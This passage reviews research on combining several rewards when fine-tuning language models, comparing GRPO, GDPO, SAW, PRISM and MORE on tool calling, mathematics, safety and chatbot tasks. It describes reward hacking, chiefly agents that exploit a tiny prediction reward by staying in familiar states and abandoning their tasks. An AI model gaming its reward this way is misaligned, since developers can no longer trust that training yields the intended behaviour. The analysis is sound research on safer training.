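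Entropy is an imperfect measure of whether a rule is informative. A rule that gives every answer the top rating has zero entropy and receives the largest weight, but it can't distinguish between answers. Its weight doesn't change which answer ranks higher, but it shrinks the differences in total reward, which would give a KL penalty more influence. A rule that uses the whole rating scale evenly has high entropy, but it could still rank answers perfectly. The paper's proof covers only rules that do not rate better answers higher, so it doesn't show that high entropy always makes a rule useless.

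The negative correlation thus describes these ten rules and the models that rated them. Li and colleagues found it again with a smaller rating model but did not train a policy on the combined reward. A policy might learn to exploit the few rules with the largest weights, which a test on fixed pairs of answers can't reveal.

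## How the training algorithm scales competing rewards

A developer who adds several rewards together chooses their weights, but the training algorithm rescales the total before it updates the policy. In GRPO, the rescaling depends on how much the rewards vary among the responses to one prompt. A reward's influence can therefore differ greatly from its chosen weight, and that influence changes from prompt to prompt and during training.

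### Stated and effective weights

If the total reward is a weighted sum of rewards $r_k$ with weights $w_k$, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives response $i$ an advantage of

$$\hat{A}_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\mathrm{total}}}\; z_{k,i}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group, $\sigma_{\mathrm{total}}$ is that of the weighted sum, and $z_{k,i}$ is the number of standard deviations by which response $i$'s score on reward $k$ is above the group's mean. The fraction is the reward's *effective weight* in that group. It grows with the reward's variation and is zero if all the responses get the same score on that reward.

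In an invented example, safety is pass-or-fail, fluency scores lie between 0.7 and 0.9, and both rewards have a weight of 1. The table shows two groups of four responses with the same fluency scores. Two responses in the first group are unsafe, and all four in the second are safe.

| Response | Fluency | Safety, mixed group | Advantage, mixed group | Safety, all-safe group | Advantage, all-safe group |
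|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | +0.88 | 1 | −1.41 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | +1.10 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | −1.10 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 | −0.88 | 1 | +1.41 |

In the mixed group, the effective weights are 1.10 for safety and 0.16 for fluency, so fluency has little effect. In the all-safe group, fluency alone determines the update, and a response 0.1 above average on fluency gets a larger advantage than a safe response did in the mixed group. Cutting the stated weight of fluency to 0.01 would change nothing in the all-safe group, because the division cancels the weight.

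This can be useful when all four responses are safe, since the policy then learns to write better. But the advantages are the same when all four are unsafe, so training makes the most fluent unsafe answer more likely. If all four are refusals, training favours the best-worded refusal.

The division also magnifies noise. If four equally good responses get fluency scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last one has an advantage of 1.73. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved training when rewards were finely graded but noisy, but made little difference in mathematics, where the reward was an exact pass or fail.

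*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes the opposite risk, in which a high-variance reward dominates the others and the policy learns to exploit it. The method rescales each reward according to its variance. The paper reports that this avoided reward hacking in simple choice problems, machine translation and instruction following.

### Standardising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed a similar method at NVIDIA. It computes advantages in three steps:

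1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the reward's weight and add them up for each response.
3. Standardise these sums across the whole batch, which contains the groups for many prompts.

The last step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, training sometimes failed.

Liu and colleagues explain the method with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. The advantages below are the values before the third step. They use the standard deviation that divides by $G-1$, which gives 0.71 where dividing by $G$ would give 1.

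| Rewards passed by each response | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| Same number | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GRPO gives a response that earns both rewards the same advantage as a response that earns only one. GDPO gives the response that earns both twice the advantage of the other.

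The paper also claims that GDPO can separate responses with equal totals. In its example, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. But the standardised scores for the two rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and GDPO gives all three responses zero as well.

Equal weights have a different effect in GDPO than in GRPO, and the difference matters for safety. In the mixed group from the invented example, each safe response gets +1 for safety and each unsafe one gets −1, while the fluency scores become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Response A, which is safe but clumsy, therefore scores −0.41 in total, and response D, which is unsafe but fluent, scores +0.41. Under GRPO, A's score was positive and D's was negative. To keep A above D in GDPO, the developer would have to set the weight of fluency below about 0.71 while leaving the weight of safety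 at 1.

With GDPO, the fluency weight still affects the advantages when every response is safe. A weight of 0.3 makes the advantages in the all-safe group ±0.42 before GDPO's last step, compared with ±1.41 under GRPO. But GDPO does not remove the noise problem, because it still scales a tiny difference in fluency up to the size of a large one before applying the weight.

### Results with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. The results are averages of five runs. With GDPO instead of GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved less, by 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct formatting.

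The paper also reports a GRPO run without division by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 29.3%, but none of the outputs had the correct format. The paper attributes this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the format reward had little influence without the division, because it ran only from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3.

The second task was mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME, a set of competition problems. In the last two rows, an answer earned the length reward only if it was correct.

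| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the plain length reward, both methods shortened the answers and reduced accuracy somewhat, though GDPO reduced it less. With the conditional reward, GDPO did better than the untrained model.

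The researchers also tried to protect accuracy by lowering the weight of the length reward. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the number of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. They explain that a policy learns an easy objective first, almost regardless of its weight. Once the length reward was conditional, changing its weight had more predictable effects.

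This remedy doesn't transfer directly to safety training. It makes the easy reward depend on the hard one, which was also the priority in this experiment. In safety training, the priority is often the easy reward, which the model can earn by refusing. If the safety reward counted only for helpful answers, a justified refusal would earn nothing.

In a programming task with three rewards, GDPO mainly improved the secondary objectives. On one test set, the model trained with GDPO passed 67.8% of test cases, compared with 68.1% for GRPO, but it gave fewer overlong answers (8.5% versus 11.2%) and wrote fewer programs that crashed or did not compile (18.8% versus 20.3%).

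### A small reward that took over training

A total reward can make an auxiliary term look harmless when it is not. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) showed this with agents that act in an environment over many steps, not with models that write prose. The main tests used ALFWorld, where a model carries out household tasks through text commands, and gave 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing.

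The auxiliary reward was for predicting what the agent would observe next. At each step, a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1, and the auxiliary reward was 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step. Over an attempt, these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so the total auxiliary reward could never exceed 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success.

Every ALFWorld run that kept this reward under standard GRPO collapsed. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the success rate peaked at 34.4% at training step 25 and was zero by step 85. The agents predicted their observations perfectly because they stayed in familiar situations, and they used all 50 steps of each attempt without completing the task. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't just stay in a dark room.

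The cause is the division by the standard deviation. If every attempt at a task fails, the attempts differ only in the prediction reward and in a small penalty for invalid actions. Let $C$ be the shared task reward, $s_i$ the accumulated change in the prediction score, $p_i$ the penalty and $\lambda$ the weight of the prediction reward. The total for attempt $i$ is $C + \lambda s_i - p_i$, and its advantage is

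$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s}) - (p_i - \bar{p})}{\sigma_{\lambda s - p} + \epsilon} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s} \qquad \text{if } \lambda\sigma_s \gg \max(\sigma_p,\, \epsilon)$$

where bars denote group means and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The condition for dominance is that the weighted prediction reward varies much more within the group than everything else does. The weight $\lambda$ then cancels, as the weight of fluency did in the all-safe group. Wang tested weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend, and all three collapsed.

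Advantages that large, impossible in a group of four, could occur because this software standardised every step of every attempt together, up to 200 values at a time. The limit for 200 values is about 14. Pooling the steps also explains how the reward could vary a lot despite its tiny total, since its ups and downs cancel only when summed over a whole attempt.

Of the remedies, subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation worked best. The table shows how many of 140 ALFWorld games the 4-billion-parameter model completed after training.

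| Training | Games completed |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward (average of three runs) | 44.1% |
| Standard GRPO with the prediction reward | 0.7% |
| Each reward standardised separately (two runs) | 27.9% and 32.1% |
| Groups in which every attempt failed left out | 40.7% |
| No division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No division and no prediction reward | 57.9% |

In the last row, the prediction reward did not help even when it was harmless. The division also has to be removed before the run collapses. When Wang removed it from a run that had already collapsed, success stayed at zero.

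The failure can occur even without groups in which every attempt fails. In WebShop, a shopping task with finely graded scores, the same reward cut success from 60.0% to 0.5%, and removing the division by the group's standard deviation brought it back to 57.5%. In ALFWorld, PPO and two other algorithms that don't use this division also avoided the collapse. One of them standardises over the whole batch.

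Variation alone did not cause a total collapse. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise that varied by the same amount, success during training fell to 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for the baseline measured in the same way. The agent could not learn to control the noise, but it could raise the prediction reward by making its own observations predictable. A language model may similarly be able to raise a likelihood-based fluency reward by repeating itself, but the study did not test this.

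Wang also tried supervised training on the correct predictions instead of rewarding them. Over three runs, this raised the average success rate to 59.5%. Training on shuffled predictions or random words worked at least as well when the starting conditions matched, so the benefit did not come from learning to predict. A gain after adding an auxiliary term is therefore weak evidence that the quality the term measures caused the gain. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs on the correct predictions collapsed.

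Most variants had only one run, all the main models came from the Qwen3 family, and training used a quarter of the usual budget, so the size of the damage may be specific to this setting. But the algebra applies whenever responses tie on the primary reward and GRPO divides by the small variation that remains.

### Weights that follow the variation

A policy learns some rewards sooner than others, and *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward the policy has nearly mastered contributes mostly noise. In one of the paper's examples, a response makes a little progress on a new reward and scores 0.04, while the other responses score 0. Random variation of 0.03 in a nearly mastered reward cancels this out, so GRPO gives the response an advantage of zero and gives +1.63 to a response that made no progress. GDPO can make a similar mistake because it rescales the noise to the same size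 as the progress.

Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW) recalculates the weights for every batch, using each reward's *coefficient of variation*, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \delta}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the mean of reward $k$ over the batch and $\delta$ is a small constant. With GRPO, SAW applies the weights to the rewards before adding them. With GDPO, it multiplies the weights by the number of rewards to preserve the overall scale, then applies them to the separately standardised scores.

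| Task and model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters (accuracy) | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Tool calling, 3 billion parameters (accuracy) | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, 1.5 billion parameters (points out of 20) | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

SAW scored higher in every pair, but most of the gains are small. He and colleagues repeated each evaluation four times, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The summarization test is the closest of these to ordinary prose. It rewarded quality and conciseness, and the same LLM judge supplied both the rewards and the final scores.

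An older method that compares the rewards' gradients, meaning the parameter changes that would increase each reward, gave similar results but more than doubled the time per training step. SAW increased that time by less than 3%.

SAW's formula could give a safety reward too little weight when violations are rare, even though a rare violation may be the most important thing left to correct. Suppose fluency has a coefficient of variation of 0.1. A pass-or-fail safety reward with a pass rate of $p$ has a coefficient of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Safety then gets 91% of the weight when half the responses are safe, 50% when 99% are, and 24% when 99.9% are. Developers can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but safety's weight still falls as violations become rarer. The coefficient also changes if a constant is added to a reward, so it is hard to interpret for a reward model with an arbitrary zero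 point.

### A separate policy for each reward

PRISM, the method in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), trains a separate *positive* policy for each reward instead of adding the rewards together. It also trains one *negative* policy to produce responses that fail on any of the rewards. All the policies use the same language model, and a short learned prefix determines which one is active. Training the negative policy changes only its own prefix, so the shared model does not learn from bad responses.

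When PRISM writes, it combines the policies' raw scores for each possible next token:

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k\, z_k^{+} - \gamma\, z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Here $z_k^{+}$ is the score from the positive policy for reward $k$, and $z^{-}$ is the score from the negative policy. The developer chooses the weights $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ and can change them after training. In a tool-calling test with three rewards, increasing $\alpha_k$ for one reward improved the quality that reward measured.

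PRISM's theory starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. In that theory, combining perfectly trained policies gives the same result as training one policy on the weighted sum of the rewards, with an extra penalty for failing on any of them. Apart from that penalty, any advantage must come from how training proceeds.

Of these methods, only PRISM was tested with a safety reward. Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on everyday instructions with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The table shows scores on instructions held back from training and on HH-RLHF, a collection that includes attempts to provoke harmful answers.

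| Method | Instructions: helpful | Instructions: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewards added | 3.03 | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.03 |
| GRPO, rewards multiplied | 3.02 | 3.48 | 3.02 | 4.03 |
| GDPO | 2.95 | 3.44 | 3.03 | 4.02 |
| PRISM | 3.17 | 3.65 | 3.14 | 4.15 |

PRISM did best on every measure, but the differences are hard to interpret because the evaluation scores seem to come from the same reward models used in training. The paper also doesn't report scores for the untrained model, error bars, refusals or readability. GDPO did no better than adding the rewards together.

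PRISM's largest gain was on science questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, where it scored 62.7 overall and GDPO scored 45.0. Much of the difference came from following the answer format. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, PRISM scored 69.3 and ordinary GRPO scored 68.7. PRISM needs more computation because each policy must score every token, but running the policies in parallel added only about 5% to the response time with three rewards.

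### Training for one goal before the other

*One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies sales and customer-service chatbots at ByteDance, which have to work out facts from a customer's profile, such as the interest on a loan, and also sound natural. When the reasoning and response rewards were added together, the model did worse on each task than when it was trained on that task's reward alone. Training also became less stable, and the standard deviation of reasoning accuracy rose from 0.030 to 0.073.

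MORE trains the model for reasoning and for responses in separate stages. It first trains the model on questions about customer profiles, then freezes a copy as the reference model. In the second stage, a KL penalty keeps the model close to this copy while it trains on the response rewards, so this stage doesn't need a reasoning reward.

The response rewards cover qualities such as naturalness, fidelity to the conversation and coverage of the customer's needs. MORE ranks them by the size of their gradients and gives the reward in position $j$ out of $n$ a weight of

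$$\lambda_j = 1 - \frac{j-1}{n}$$

With five rewards, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Using ranks prevents one very large gradient from taking nearly all the weight.

The researchers removed each part in turn on the sales data:

| Version | Naturalness | Reasoning | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.28 |
| Without adaptive weights | 0.97 | 1.44 | 1.18 |
| Both goals trained together | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
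| Without reasoning training | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.20 |

Training for both goals together improved reasoning but produced less natural responses than leaving out the reasoning training. The adaptive weights mattered most for naturalness.

An LLM judge supplied these scores and most of the training rewards. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, who also preferred MORE to three other training methods. In a two-week live test, MORE raised sales conversions by 16.5% relative to the existing system, which followed a fixed script. The test therefore doesn't show whether MORE combines rewards better than other methods.

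### Where the methods disagree

The studies give conflicting evidence about dividing by the standard deviation. Removing the division prevented the collapse of Wang's agents, but it left the model in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments unable to learn the format. Both results make sense if each reward's influence depends on its own scale once the division is removed. Removing it would then help when the small reward should have little influence, as in Wang's experiments, and do harm when the developer needs that reward.

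Standardising each reward separately has also had mixed results. It helped in most of Liu and colleagues' tests and in Ye and colleagues' captioning experiments. It did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO in He and colleagues' larger tool-calling test, and with Wang's prediction reward it did worse than leaving that reward out.

There is also no agreement on whether a reward that varies more should get more weight. SAW gives it more, and MORE favours rewards with larger gradients. ENCORE gives less weight to safety rules whose ratings are widely spread, on the grounds that such ratings are less accurate. Wang's experiments suggest that variation can be dangerous if the policy can raise the reward without doing the task. SAW would not have prevented that collapse, because once every attempt in a batch fails, the task reward has no variation and SAW gives it no weight.

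None of these studies tested its method with safety as the primary reward and text quality as an auxiliary one. PRISM's experiment came closest, but it treated helpfulness and harmlessness as equal goals and did not include a run trained on safety alone, so it can't show whether the method prevents the quality collapse that such training can cause.
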